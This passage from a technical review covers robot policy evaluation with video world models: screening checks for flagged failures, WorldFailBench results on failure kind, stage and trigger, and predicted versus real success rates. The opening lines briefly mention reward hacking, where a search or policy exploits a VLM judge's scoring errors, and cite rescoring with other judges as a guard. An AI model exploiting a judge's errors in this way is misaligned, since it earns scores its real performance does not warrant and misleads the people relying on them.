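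Wan and colleagues explain that a judge's errors partly average out over an ordinary collection of rollouts, but a search can exploit them, as in the reward hacking that Seo and colleagues warn about. For policies trained on one judge's scores, Wan and colleagues suggest rescoring the results with other judges not used in training. The same precaution makes sense for a failure search, although different judges can make the same errors.

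### Five checks before a robot trial

These findings suggest a way to screen a flagged rollout before anyone sets up the scene on a robot. The order of the steps is based on reasoning and has not been tested, and some steps have more evidence behind them than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Look for impossible events before the failure | Partial: experiments show that software can detect visual errors, but don't count the false flags this removes |
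| 2. Regenerate the rollout with new noise | Partial: variance between draws predicted poor video in simulated tasks |
| 3. Check that the arm followed its commands | Partial: Hansen and Wang tested for ignored actions in simulation; checking a single rollout by eye is reasoned advice |
| 4. Compare the scene with the training data | Weak: distance to the data was a poorer predictor in simulation; how to use it is reasoned advice |
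| 5. Have a person review the judge's label | Good: two groups measured frequent judge errors on generated robot video |

Suppose a policy receives the instruction "put the orange in the bowl". In the generated video, the gripper lifts the orange and carries it towards the bowl, but the orange slips out and rolls off the table. A VLM judge labels the rollout a failure.

The tester first steps backwards through the video from the slip, frame by frame and in every camera view, and compares the scene with the opening photograph. Here the orange keeps its size, nothing appears or vanishes, and the views agree. If a spoon had appeared beside the bowl and the arm had swerved to avoid it, the tester would reject the video and run the scene again. A spoon that appeared after the slip would matter less because it couldn't have caused the slip. The software from Khose and colleagues can't do this check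 because it needs a real recording of the same episode, but the learned detectors from Mei and colleagues and from *HaWMPO* can help.

Next, the tester generates ten more videos from the same photograph and the same actions, each with new noise. The actions stay fixed so that only the noise can change the outcome; if the policy ran again, it might choose different movements. If the judge reports a failure in seven of the ten, the slip is not a one-off accident of the noise, but the model could still be making the same mistake each time. Ctrl-World, for example, almost never showed the laptop lid closing, so nearly all of ten repeats would have shown a failure, even though the real robot usually closed the lid.

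A failure that disappears on regeneration may also be real but rare. This matters most for a method like StressDream, which searches for unusual noise and constrains that noise only through its plausibility terms. Regenerating with fresh random noise will often remove such a failure whether or not it is real, so repeating the search from several random starts is a fairer test.

For the third check, the tester compares the arm in the video with the commands it received. The Gemini Robotics team, for example, draws the commanded poses over the generated frames. In the orange video, the commands keep the gripper closed and the fingers stay closed, so the model didn't invent a release. A mismatch while the arm moves through empty air points to an error in the model. A mismatch during contact may be correct, because a real arm also stops short when it hits something. The tester can also give the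 model the actions from a different rollout. If the video hardly changes, the model is ignoring the actions, and its failures are weak evidence about the policy.

The tester then searches the world model's training data for similar scenes, in this case a gripper carrying something round, including attempts where it dropped the object. If there are many, the slip is more credible. If there are none, the tester should move the flag down the list but keep it, because policies often fail in unfamiliar scenes too, and discarding every such scene would lose many of the real failures along with the false ones.

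Finally, a person labels the original video and the ten repeats as "success", "failure" or "broken video", without seeing the judge's labels. This step follows regeneration so that the person can check the judge's labels on the repeats too. In two of the seven repeats that the judge labeled failures, the person might find that the orange landed in the bowl behind the gripper. That leaves five failures in ten, which is still enough to justify a trial on the robot but is not an estimate of how often the real robot would drop the orange.

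### Why a plausible failure can still be false

Everything in the orange video could happen, since grippers do drop oranges. Whether this gripper would drop this orange depends on the force of its fingers and the friction of the peel. The opening photograph shows neither, so the model had to estimate both. If it underestimated the friction, it would generate a realistic video of a slip that wouldn't happen on the real robot.

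A check for impossible events improves the odds that a remaining failure is real only if it rejects false failures more often than real ones. It will catch a spoon that appears from nowhere, but an invented slip that is physically possible passes as easily as a real one. The check therefore helps more when more of the invented failures look impossible.

For the earlier example of a policy that fails once in 20 attempts, the X Square error rates would give 43 real failures and 99 invented ones. If half of the invented failures contained something visibly impossible, and the tester removed all of those without losing a real one, precision would rise from 30% to about 46%. It would reach 80% only if nearly nine in ten of the invented failures could be removed this way.

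The other checks don't solve this problem. New noise doesn't change the model's assumptions about friction, and the arm can follow every command perfectly while the orange behaves wrongly. The model's own warning signals have the same weakness, since a model that is consistently wrong may show little variation between draws. Wan and colleagues make a similar point about judging a policy by its own signals, noting that a failure that looks familiar to the model can still receive a high score. A person who reviews the label can confirm that the orange fell in the video, but not that it would fall in a real trial. That requires information the world model never had, such as a measurement of the grip or the results of real attempts.

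## Whether the simulated failure matches the real one in kind, stage and trigger

A policy has to put a cloth in a basket. The real robot grasps the cloth but drops it. In the world model, the same policy, starting from the same image, tries to pick up the basket instead. Both rollouts fail, so the four-way table counts the pair as a real failure that the world model correctly flagged. But an engineer who has only the generated video will conclude that the policy confuses the two objects, and may spend a week recording demonstrations with more varied instructions. Training on them probably won't stop the robot from dropping the cloth, because the policy already reaches for the right object.

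The example comes from WorldFailBench, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026. They distinguish agreement on outcomes, where the simulated and real rollouts both fail, from agreement on failures, where they also go wrong in the same way, at the same point in the task and under the same conditions. Agreement on outcomes may be enough to choose between two policies, but an engineer trying to repair a policy also needs agreement on failures.

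### What a wrong diagnosis costs

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the diagnosis. It studies a simulated robot that drives between workspaces and handles objects at each. The robot completed 19 of 100 episodes. The group traced each of the other 81 to the earliest error from which the robot never recovered: 21% were planning errors, 26% came from parking in a bad position for the arm, and 53% were handling errors.

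They then added a separate remedy for each group and left the policy unchanged. Summaries of demonstration videos and a visual memory helped with planning, a distance check determined when the robot should move its base, and a geometric correction adjusted the gripper. Wrong destinations fell from nine to none, bad parking positions from 11 to one, and misaligned or empty grasps from ten to three. Overall success rose to 47%. A wrong diagnosis would have wasted much of this effort, because a better parking position doesn't help a robot that puts the cup in the wrong cupboard.

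*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) compares targeted and untargeted training data on a different task, indoor navigation. Extra data from places where the robot tended to fail, such as near blank walls and thin objects, cut its failure rate from 46% to 18%. The same amount of data from all over the building cut it only to 34%. Data aimed at a failure the robot doesn't have could help even less.

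Scoring by outcome hides such mistakes. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people rate generated rollouts from 0 to 3 by comparing them with real ones. A rollout gets at least 2 if its outcome is right, even if the objects are distorted or the arm strays from its path, and at most 1 otherwise. The rollout in which the robot reaches for the basket would probably get a 2.

### How WorldFailBench compares failures

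Zhang and colleagues ran each policy in a reference environment, either a physics simulator or a real robot. They also ran it in a closed loop inside each world model, starting from the same image and robot position as in the reference run.

| Reference environment | Robot | Tasks | Policies per task | Reference rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin | Two simulated arms | 20 | 5 | 5,000 |
| LIBERO | One simulated arm | 10 | 3 | 1,500 |
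| G1 | Real humanoid | 2 | 4 | 400 |

The RoboTwin policies are LingBot-VLA-v2, FastWAM and three versions of π0.5 trained on different amounts of data. The seven world models are Ctrl-World, Cosmos-Predict-2.5, DreamDojo, GE-Sim 2.0, BWM (RoboTwin only), A2World and DW05. The team trained every model for another 60,000 steps on expert recordings from each environment, and these recordings probably contain few failures. Policies received a single camera view, so the world models didn't have the wrist cameras that helped Ctrl-World elsewhere.

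Two VLM judges, Doubao-Seed-2-1-Pro and ChatGPT 6, labelled each generated video and each G1 video as a success or a failure. They agreed on 90.1% of videos, and an expert settled the rest. The simulated reference rollouts were labelled using the simulator's success test. Two experts then labelled every failure by kind and stage. They agreed 92% of the time, and a third expert resolved the differences.

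A failure's kind is either planning or execution. A planning failure is a wrong choice of object, goal or order, such as laying three blocks in a row when the instruction was to stack them. An execution failure is a reasonable attempt that goes wrong physically, such as a bottle tipping over on release. The stage is the step of the task, such as "grasp" or "place", at which the decisive error happens. These labels describe what an observer can see, so a robot that reaches for the basket instead of the cloth gets the same label whether it misread the instruction or failed to recognise the cloth.

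Under the prompt, the judges had to ignore visual glitches unless the glitches hid the outcome. If the cloth vanished from the video and the task failed as a result, the experts would presumably have had to blame the policy for that too, so some disagreements in the results may come from broken videos.

The reference environment can give different results from the same starting scene because policies choose their actions partly at random. The team therefore reran all the policies in both simulators from the same starting scenes and compared the new rollouts with the original ones. A perfect world model would match the original rollouts about as well as this rerun did. Nobody repeated the G1 trials, so there is no such baseline for the real robot.

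### Four measures of kind and stage

For a given policy and task, let f_ref(c) be the share of all reference rollouts, successes included, that end in a failure of kind c, and f_wm(c) the same share in the world model. The type frequency error is the average difference over the two kinds:

TFE = ½ Σ_c |f_ref(c) − f_wm(c)|.

Suppose 5 of 50 reference rollouts end in planning failures and 20 in execution failures, while 50 rollouts in the world model give 20 planning failures and 5 execution failures. The success rate is 50% in both, but the frequency of each failure type is off by 30 percentage points, so the error is 30 points.

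The stage frequency error adds up the differences over all stages s instead of averaging them,

SFE = Σ_s |f_ref(s) − f_wm(s)|,

and runs from 0 to 2.

The other two measures test whether the world model preserves differences between policies. For each stage, the team computes the Pearson correlation between how often each of the five policies fails there in the reference and how often it fails there in the world model. The correlation is 1 if the two frequencies rise together in an exact linear relationship and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Averaging over stages and then over tasks gives the stage-specific policy correlation. The type-specific policy correlation is calculated the same way, with kinds of failure in place of stages.

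All four measures compare totals, so a world model could get every rollout wrong and still score perfectly if the errors cancelled. The frequency errors also rise when a model generates the right kind of failure too often. If a policy drops the cloth in 10% of reference rollouts and in 70% of generated ones, the type frequency error is again 30 points, although the diagnosis is correct.

### Similar success rates, different failures

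On RoboTwin, every model was far from the rerun:

| | Type frequency error (points) | Stage frequency error | Success-rate correlation | Failure-stage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rerun | 6.1 | 0.094 | 0.942 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 15.9 | 0.655 | 0.597 | 0.052 |
| Ctrl-World | 17.1 | 0.633 | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 18.4 | 0.721 | 0.260 | −0.004 |
| A2World | 21.1 | 0.783 | 0.043 | −0.061 |
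| DreamDojo | 22.4 | 0.667 | −0.307 | −0.123 |
| BWM | 23.6 | 0.751 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | 33.5 | 0.817 | −0.083 | −0.046 |

DW05 predicts moderately well which policies succeed more often (a correlation of 0.597), but it barely predicts which policy tends to fail at which stage (0.052). Correlations over five policies are noisy, but noise can't explain most of the gap between 0.052 and the rerun's 0.903, because the rerun used the same five policies.

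When the FastWAM policy has to arrange three blocks by size, 66% of rollouts in the reference fail at grasping the smallest block and 16% fail at putting a block down. In DreamDojo, 6% fail at that grasp and 46% at placement. The overall failure rates are fairly close, at 88% in the reference and 76% in DreamDojo, but the stage frequency error is 1.12 out of a possible 2. DreamDojo moved the main failure from grasping to placement for all five policies. An engineer relying on its videos would work on placement, when the robot's main problem is picking up the smallest block.

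The previous sections suggested that generated video shows where the gripper goes more reliably than whether it keeps hold of an object. If so, correlations should be higher for planning failures than for execution failures. They were in four of the seven models, including DW05 (0.456 for planning and 0.348 for execution) and A2World (0.353 and −0.086). Execution failures had the higher correlation in the other three, so the support is weak.

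Results on LIBERO were worse. Type frequency errors ranged from 27.1 to 38.1 points, compared with 4.5 for the rerun, largely because DreamDojo generated too many failures. On a task that begins with grasping a can of soup, the three policies failed at that grasp in 18%, 36% and 26% of reference rollouts, but in 100%, 100% and 98% of DreamDojo rollouts. DreamDojo identified the right stage, but a tester relying on it would reject a usable policy. In *MiraBench*, the same family of models kept showing successes after spoiled grasps, so whether a model shows too many successes or too many failures apparently depends on the robot and the training data, and one measurement can't be assumed to hold for other setups.

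### The angle at which the bottle task fails

A failure also has a trigger, the change in the scene that turns success into failure. Zhang and colleagues looked for triggers by moving, turning or resizing one object in small steps and running the policy ten times at each step in the simulator. They marked a candidate boundary wherever the success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points from one step to the next. They kept 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions per simulator, 20 for each type of change.

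Selecting the largest differences from batches of ten rollouts exaggerates them, because some are due to chance. The team therefore fixed the list of pairs, ran ten new rollouts at each end of every pair, and used only these as the reference. They also ran ten rollouts at each end in each world model.

For each pair of conditions, let Δ_ref be the reference success rate in the condition that looked easier at first minus the rate in the other, and let Δ_wm be the same difference in the world model. Order accuracy is the share of pairs in which Δ_ref and Δ_wm have the same sign (Δ_ref · Δ_wm > 0). Gap error is the average of |Δ_ref − Δ_wm|.

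In one RoboTwin task, LingBot-VLA-v2 has to adjust a bottle. It succeeds in all reference rollouts with the bottle turned to −60 degrees and in none at −80 degrees, so Δ_ref is 100 points. The world models A2World and GE-Sim 2.0 both show a drop of 20 points. The direction is right, so this pair of angles counts towards their order accuracy, but their gap error is 80 points. Another model shows no change, which counts as a wrong direction and gives a gap error of 100 points. The remaining four show the policy doing better at −80 degrees, so their gap errors are above 100 points.

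A tester who saw a 20-point drop might note the bottle's angle as a minor weakness. With one of the other four models, an automatic search for angles that cause more failures would start by turning the bottle the wrong way.

Over all 60 RoboTwin pairs, the best order accuracy among the world models was 68.5% for changes of position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size, while the rerun scored 95% to 100%. Ctrl-World was the best model for size but scored only 35.9% for orientation. Gap errors were between 46 and 72 points, compared with at most two for the rerun. The world models understated the effect of the change in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), but these comparisons are far from independent because they come from seven models on the same 60 pairs.

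Zhang and colleagues conclude that such errors can make a policy look more robust than it is. That holds if the model shows success in both conditions. A model that shows failure in both also understates the difference, as happened on LIBERO. When the team turned a book from 40 to 50 degrees, reference success fell from 100% to 70%, but DreamDojo, DW05 and GE-Sim 2.0 showed 0% success at both angles. No model got the direction right in more than 17.5% of LIBERO pairs for any type of change. The 95.2% figure therefore shows that these models are insensitive to the scene, but not whether they overestimate or underestimate success.

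The test also requires a model to put the failure boundary in the right place. The world models ran only at the two ends of each pair, so a model in which the bottle task collapses between −80 and −100 degrees scores no better than one in which it never collapses. The first model is more useful to a tester, because a boundary that is 20 degrees off still shows that the bottle's angle is worth checking on the robot.

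### Two checks against real robots

The 400 G1 rollouts are the only part of WorldFailBench that can be compared with runs on a real robot. The G1, a humanoid robot, swept trash into a dustpan and put clothes in a basket. Each task had four versions of a policy, and their real success rates ranged from 28% to 78%.

| World model | Type frequency error (points) | Stage frequency error |
|---|---|---|
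| GE-Sim 2.0 | 9.2 | 0.473 |
| A2World | 9.3 | 0.337 |
| Ctrl-World | 10.8 | 0.616 |
| DreamDojo | 16.2 | 0.707 |
| DW05 | 18.0 | 0.685 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | 23.6 | 0.834 |

The type errors are smaller than in the simulators. With 50 rollouts per policy and about half failing, even a perfect model would differ from the robot by roughly four to seven points by chance, so the top two models may have come close to the best possible score. Chance is less likely to explain the stage errors, since it would produce about 0.2 at most. GE-Sim 2.0 and A2World thus got the mix of planning and execution failures about right but were less accurate about when failures occurred.

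DW05, the best model on RoboTwin by success-rate correlation and type error, came fifth of six here on type error. The ranking also changed between the two real tasks. A2World's failure-stage correlation was 0.47 for sweeping and 0.05 for clothes. Each of these figures is based on four policy versions and could easily change with more data, but they don't support choosing a world model by its results on one task and trusting it on another.

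*SC3-Eval*, which describes a world model from NVIDIA, Physical Intelligence and several universities, reports a more direct test because it compares real and generated rollouts in pairs. Seven versions of π0.5 each tried to clear a table from 36 or 37 starting arrangements, both on the robot and in a closed loop in the world model. Annotators who didn't know which videos were real labeled each rollout as no failure, or as a failure to follow the instruction, to lift the object or to place it. The table gives the share of real rollouts whose paired generated rollout received the same label.

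| What happened on the robot | SC3-Eval | Ctrl-World |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to follow the instruction | 61% | 47% |
| Failed to lift | 80% | 71% |
| Failed to place | 31% | 25% |
| No failure | 53% | 35% |
| Average | 56% | 45% |

A model that gave every rollout the same label would average 25%, so both carry information about the kind of failure. The three failure rows measure a stricter form of recall, which counts a real failure as found only if the generated one is of the same kind. By that standard, SC3-Eval found 57% of failures on average, but fewer than a third of placing failures. Placing is the last stage, so a generated rollout has the most time to diverge from the real one before reaching it.

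The bottom category is just as important for anyone searching for failures. Of the real attempts without any error, 47% had a generated twin with one. That is much higher than X Square's one in ten, although an attempt here had to meet three criteria to count as error-free. Some of the mismatches must also come from variation in the robot's own behavior, and without repeated real trials we can't tell how far above 56% a perfect model would score.

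### What the boundary tests leave open

All the boundary tests used simulators as the reference, for practical reasons. Testing one policy on one task, with one object moved along a single line from −40 to 40 centimetres in steps of 4, takes 21 positions. Ten rollouts at each position make 210, and on a real robot somebody would have to put the object back for each one.

But a physics simulator can also fail under different conditions from a real robot. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares simulated and real episodes in pairs and finds that they agree on the outcome between 56% and 91% of the time, depending on the policy. In 57 of the 67 disagreements, the policy succeeded in the simulator and failed on the robot. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter and easily pushed aside. The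 simulated bottle task may likewise fail at a different angle from a real one. A world model trained on real footage could even score lower for correctly predicting the real outcome. This is less of a worry in WorldFailBench, because its models had extra training on recordings from the simulators they were compared with.

A coarser test would be affordable on hardware. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) proposes one for conventional simulators, because a simulator can rank policies correctly and still be wrong about which changes hurt them. For each type of change d, with success rate S_d, the sensitivity is

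I_d = (S_max − S_d) / (S_max − S_min),

where S_max and S_min are the policy's best and worst success rates over all the changes. Suppose a real policy succeeds 90% of the time with a new background, 60% under new lighting and 30% at a different table height. The sensitivities are 0, 0.5 and 1. A world model that showed 50%, 35% and 20% would have exactly the same sensitivities, so it would receive full marks for telling the tester to worry about table height, despite understating every difference by half. The measure needs only one success rate per type of change, and real trials like those for RoboART already supply that. It breaks down when a model shows the same success rate everywhere, as three did with the book, because the denominator is then zero.

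WorldFailBench also didn't include Google DeepMind's Veo simulator, the system with the most developed hazard tests. No comparable study has measured how often Veo's failures match the real robot's in kind, stage or trigger.

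## Predicted and real success rates: what paired robot trials showed

The Gemini Robotics team checked the Veo simulator's success rates against those of a real robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* reports more than 1,600 real trials, and people scored the results. The team didn't sort Veo's failures by kind or stage.

The first comparison tested eight checkpoints (trained versions) of the policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction under familiar conditions. Each simulated rollout started from the first images from the robot's four cameras. If every checkpoint attempted every combination, there were 640 real trials. Most of the remaining real trials would belong to the second comparison, in which five checkpoints faced a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or a new object to handle. The team had to rebuild these edited scenes by hand,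 so the real and simulated versions matched less exactly.

### Two measures of agreement

Most studies of this kind report the same two numbers. The Pearson correlation r shows how closely the predicted and real success rates of several policies follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) shows how badly the world model gets the order of the policies wrong:

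MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ,

where n is the number of policies, Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if the model reverses the order of policies i and j and 0 if it doesn't. A world model that gets the whole order right scores 0.

Take three policies, X, Y and Z, that succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of real attempts, and a world model that predicts 50%, 20% and 30%. The model has Y and Z the wrong way round. Their real rates differ by 10 points, so Y and Z each contribute 0.10, X contributes nothing, and the MMRV is 0.20 / 3, or about 0.07. The Pearson correlation is 0.79. Neither number reflects the fact that the predictions are 30 points too low on average. Taking another 20 points off every prediction would leave both unchanged. (*SC3-Eval* describes the Pearson correlation as a measure of absolute calibration, which it isn't.)

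### Veo's results in familiar and changed scenes

In familiar conditions, the Veo simulator ranked the eight checkpoints accurately, and its predictions had a strong linear correlation with the real success rates.

For the changed scenes, the team first compared how much each kind of change hurt its strongest checkpoint. The simulator predicted that the soft toys would matter least, the cloth more, and a new object most. The real results agreed with these predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. But the correlation is based on only four points, one for each kind of change. If predictions and results were unrelated and both normally distributed, a correlation over four points would be equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so a value of 0.86 or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time. An engineer might also have guessed without the simulator that picking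 up an unfamiliar object is harder than ignoring one.

The team then compared the five checkpoints under each kind of change. The predicted success rates closely followed the real ones for the cloth and for both sizes of toy. With new objects, all five checkpoints did badly on the robot, so there was little difference between them for the simulator to predict. The comparison therefore provides the least evidence about the scenes that produce the most failures, which is a problem for a failure search.

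Predicted success was also consistently lower than real success. This was true of the checkpoints in familiar conditions and of the strongest checkpoint in changed scenes. The difference between the two rates has a simple relation to the four-way table:

predicted success − real success = (hidden failures − invented failures) / number of trials.

When the predicted success rate is too low, the world model's false failures therefore outnumber the real failures it missed. This also limits precision. If the robot fails in 30 of 100 trials and the world model predicts 50 failures, at most 30 of those 50 can be real, so precision can't exceed 60%. It may be much lower, since some of the predicted failures may be in trials where the robot succeeds.

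### Why predictions can be too low or too high

WorldGym (Quevedo et al., June 2025) overestimated some success rates and underestimated others. Its first version evaluated OpenVLA, a published VLA policy, on the LIBERO household tasks. The world model's training data included OpenVLA rollouts, so Quevedo and colleagues then added three levels of random noise to the policy's actions to make them differ from that data. "True" success in the table comes from the LIBERO physics simulator, not from a robot.

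| What the world model evaluated | True success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA on LIBERO-Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long | 47% | 16% |
| OpenVLA with weak noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA with medium noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA with strong noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

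The world model put the three noise levels in the right order, and the four groups of tasks too, so a ranking would look excellent. The failures look much worse. On LIBERO-Spatial the policy failed 9% of the time and the model showed failure 31% of the time, so at most 29% of the flagged failures could be real. With weak noise the policy failed 91% of the time and the model showed failure only 50% of the time, so recall was at most 55%. (These limits are rough, because the standard errors of the predictions run from 6 to 16 points.)

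Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Let s be the real success rate, i the share of real successes that the model turns into failures, and h the share of real failures that it shows as successes. The predicted success rate is then

p = s(1 − i) + (1 − s)h,

which equals s only when s = h / (i + h). A policy better than that looks worse than it is, because it offers the model many successes to spoil. A policy worse than that looks better than it is. With the X Square error rates from the opening section, where i was about 10% and h about 14%, the crossover lies at 56%. A policy that really succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 82% of the time, and one that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 21% of the time. The same world model, with no change in its error rates, would underestimate one and overestimate the other.

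WorldGym's familiar policy was fairly good, and its noisy versions almost always failed. A predicted success rate can't be too low when the real rate is zero, so some of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar actions may come from comparing a good policy with bad ones. Quevedo and colleagues attribute the overestimates to the unfamiliar actions, which they think make the model more likely to hallucinate a success. Comparing the noise levels suggests that the kind of action does matter. With strong noise, every attempt failed, and the model showed 12% of these failures as successes. With weak noise, the model predicted a 50% success rate and the real rate was 9%, so it must have shown at least 45% of the failures as successes. The model thus showed a larger share of failures as successes when the movements were slightly wrong than when they were wildly wrong, as the two-factor account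 of optimism bias predicts for near misses.

Several things can make i large and lower the predicted success rate. An episode succeeds only if every step goes right, so a single glitch, such as an orange vanishing, can turn a success into a failure. Glitches that turn a failure into a clean success are probably rarer. Longer tasks also leave more time for errors. On LIBERO-Long the predicted rate was a third of the true rate, compared with three-quarters on LIBERO-Spatial. In discussing its own low predictions, the Gemini Robotics team refers to the simulator's known weaknesses, which include contact with small objects.

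The judge can also mistake successes for failures. WorldGym's judge, GPT-4o, rejected 5% of the successes in original recordings from LIBERO and 19% of those from RT-1, a collection of real-robot recordings, but it seldom accepted a failure. Rules for handling broken videos can have the same effect. The *SC3-Eval* world model can estimate the robot's actions from its own generated frames, and the program stops a rollout when the estimate strays too far from the commanded actions. At the chosen setting, it stopped about 5% of rollouts, and the correlation with the real robot's results improved. A stricter setting stopped 10%, and the correlation on the familiar task fell from 0.984 to 0.941. The team concludes that the stricter rule mostly cut off rollouts that would have continued correctly, and so recorded successes as failures.

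Predicted success rates rise when the video model has seen mostly successes in training or responds too weakly to the actions. A text prompt might also raise them. WorldEval, an early system for testing policies in generated video, gives its video model both an encoding of the policy's actions and the written instruction, which describes the result the robot is supposed to achieve.

The two studies also tested different kinds of unfamiliarity. The Gemini Robotics team put new objects on the table and ran an ordinary policy, and the predicted success rates for the strongest checkpoint stayed too low. Quevedo and colleagues kept the same scenes but used unusual movements, and the predicted rates became far too high. A failure search may combine new objects and unusual movements, for instance when a new object makes the policy move in ways that nobody recorded.

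The direction of the bias can vary even on the same type of robot. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) also used a two-armed ALOHA robot in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*. Policies tended to score slightly higher in their world model than in reality on three of four tasks, all except pushing a T-shaped block into position. They trained a small, separate model for each task on about 600 episodes of play, in which a person moves the robot and objects around. Correcting for the bias requires measuring it for the specific world model, task and judge.

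### Later comparisons with real robots

Two of the later studies used existing results from RoboArena, a benchmark of real-world trials on a standard setup with a single Panda arm, instead of running new robot trials. One is RoboWorld, the fast system by Jeon and colleagues. The other is *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt and colleagues, 2026), in which Runway, a company that sells video models, tested its own product. Human graders gave more than 16,000 ratings for that study, about ten per rollout. By contrast, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran over 1,000 new real trials for *WorldEval*, using four policies: Diffusion Policy, OpenVLA, DexVLA and π0.

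| Study | Robot | Policies | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Two-armed AgileX | 4 | 5 tasks, 40 rollouts per task | r = 0.94 and MMRV = 0.04, averaged over 3 tasks |
| *SC3-Eval* | One arm clearing a table | 7 versions of π0.5 | 36 or 37 matched starts per policy | r = 0.93, MMRV = 0.12 |
| Wang and colleagues | Two-armed ALOHA | 4 types, at several stages of training | 4 tasks, 20 starts each | r between 0.85 and 0.99, depending on the task |
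| Jeon and colleagues | Single Panda arm | 8 | 4,186 generated rollouts, existing real scores | r = 0.99 |
| Chen and colleagues | Single Panda arm | 8 | 1,450 generated rollouts, existing real scores | r = 0.95, MMRV = 0.03 |
| Ma and colleagues | Robot with three camera views | Versions of one policy, GigaBrain | 2,989 recordings of 8 tasks, about half of them with a person in control | A score of 0 to 3 for each generated episode |

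The WorldEval average covers only the three tasks that Li and colleagues also built in a conventional physics simulator. In the simulator, the same policies had a correlation of just 0.41, although the simulated robot had the same body as the real one. This is good evidence that generated video can be better than a conventional simulator for ranking policies.

WorldEval also reports a version of DexVLA that raised both arms straight up on the real robot, a dangerous movement. The generated video for the same policy broke up into coloured blocks. Li and colleagues suggest that the policy's internal representation of its actions was too poor for the video model to interpret, and they propose using such collapses as a safety alarm. One example can't show how often this would work, but it does complicate the screening of flagged rollouts, because a tester who discarded every broken video would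 have missed this warning.

Jeon and colleagues found that the correlation with RoboArena depended on how rollouts were scored. It was 0.90 when their judge, GPT-4o, labelled each rollout a success or a failure, and 0.99 when it gave 0 to 5 points for progress. Under the points scheme, a robot that has reached the right object keeps 3 or 4 points even if the object then disappears from the video. The higher correlation may come from giving the policy credit for partial progress, from penalizing the world model's mistakes less, or both. Either way, the scheme suits ranking better than searching for failures, because a tester still has to decide whether a rollout with 3 points shows a mistake by the robot or an error in the video.

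*SC3-Eval* calculates its correlation of 0.93 between predicted and real success rates over 21 points, three for each of seven policies. The three points are the policy's success rates for following the instruction, lifting and placing. These criteria differ greatly in difficulty, with real success rates of 45% to 96% for following the instruction and 1% to 45% for placing. A predictor that gave every policy the average real rate for each criterion would therefore reach a correlation of 0.76, even though it couldn't tell any two policies apart. The reported 0.93 is clearly better than this, but 0.76 is a more suitable baseline for judging it than zero.

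Four of the seven policies put utensils in a bin and trash in a can, as in the world model's training data, and the correlation for these was 0.98. The other three had to swap the two destinations, which the training data never showed, and the correlation fell to 0.87. When the team fed the world model the actions recorded on the robot instead of letting the policies react to the generated video, the correlation for the swapped task was 0.96. The world model could therefore reproduce the unfamiliar task fairly well when given the robot's recorded actions, but more went wrong when the policies had to choose their actions from generated images.

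### What a correlation over five or eight policies can establish

With so few policies, even a high correlation is imprecise. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 0.99 for eight policies and a correlation of 0.95, and from 0.09 to 0.99 for five policies and a correlation of 0.90. Both intervals are calculated as if the policies were a random sample from a larger population. They are often versions of one network, or whichever policies their developers published, so the interval for the next policy should be wider still.

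One very weak policy can also produce most of the correlation. Five policies might succeed in 5%, 50%, 52%, 54% and 56% of real attempts, while a world model predicts 5%, 56%, 54%, 52% and 50%. The model ranks the four better policies in reverse order, yet the correlation is 0.98 and the MMRV is only 0.04. Running 80 real trials per policy wouldn't reliably rank these four either, since a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of almost six points. But developers usually want to compare this month's policy with last month's, and those two tend to have similar success rates. Chen and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem. Their graders correctly identified the best and worst of the eight policies but swapped some similar ones in between.

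The studies aren't fully independent. RoboWorld and the Runway report both take their real scores from RoboArena, so they don't show that the method works on another robot. Most of the high correlations come from groups testing their own world models on tasks close to the training data. In WorldFailBench, Zhang and colleagues tested models that others had built, and the best correlation between predicted and reference success on the RoboTwin tasks was about 0.6.

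Still, luck can't explain correlations this high in so many groups' trials, with different robots and policies. A team with ten candidate policies and one week of robot time can reasonably use a tested world model to drop the worst ones. Chen and colleagues recommend roughly this, and state that their study tests rankings, not absolute success rates.

The evidence that predictions are right for particular scenes is much weaker. In another experiment, Jeon and colleagues used an image editor to move RoboArena photographs into eight extreme settings, including a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a nuclear facility, and ran the same policies in the world model from 746 of the edited pictures. The scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the real RoboArena scores, which came from ordinary rooms. This was hardly lower than the correlation for matching scenes, so good policies apparently score well in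 almost any setting that the world model generates. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the model correctly predicts what would happen in a particular setting. Jeon and colleagues take the result as a sign that the method could evaluate policies for places where nobody can run trials, but the comparison included no real trials in the extreme settings.

### Why a good ranking says little about one flagged rollout

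A model can rank policies correctly even when it gets individual failures wrong. If i and h are the same for every policy, the formula for predicted success makes p linear in s, with slope 1 − i − h. As long as that slope is positive, the predicted order matches the real one, and the correlation approaches 1 with enough rollouts.

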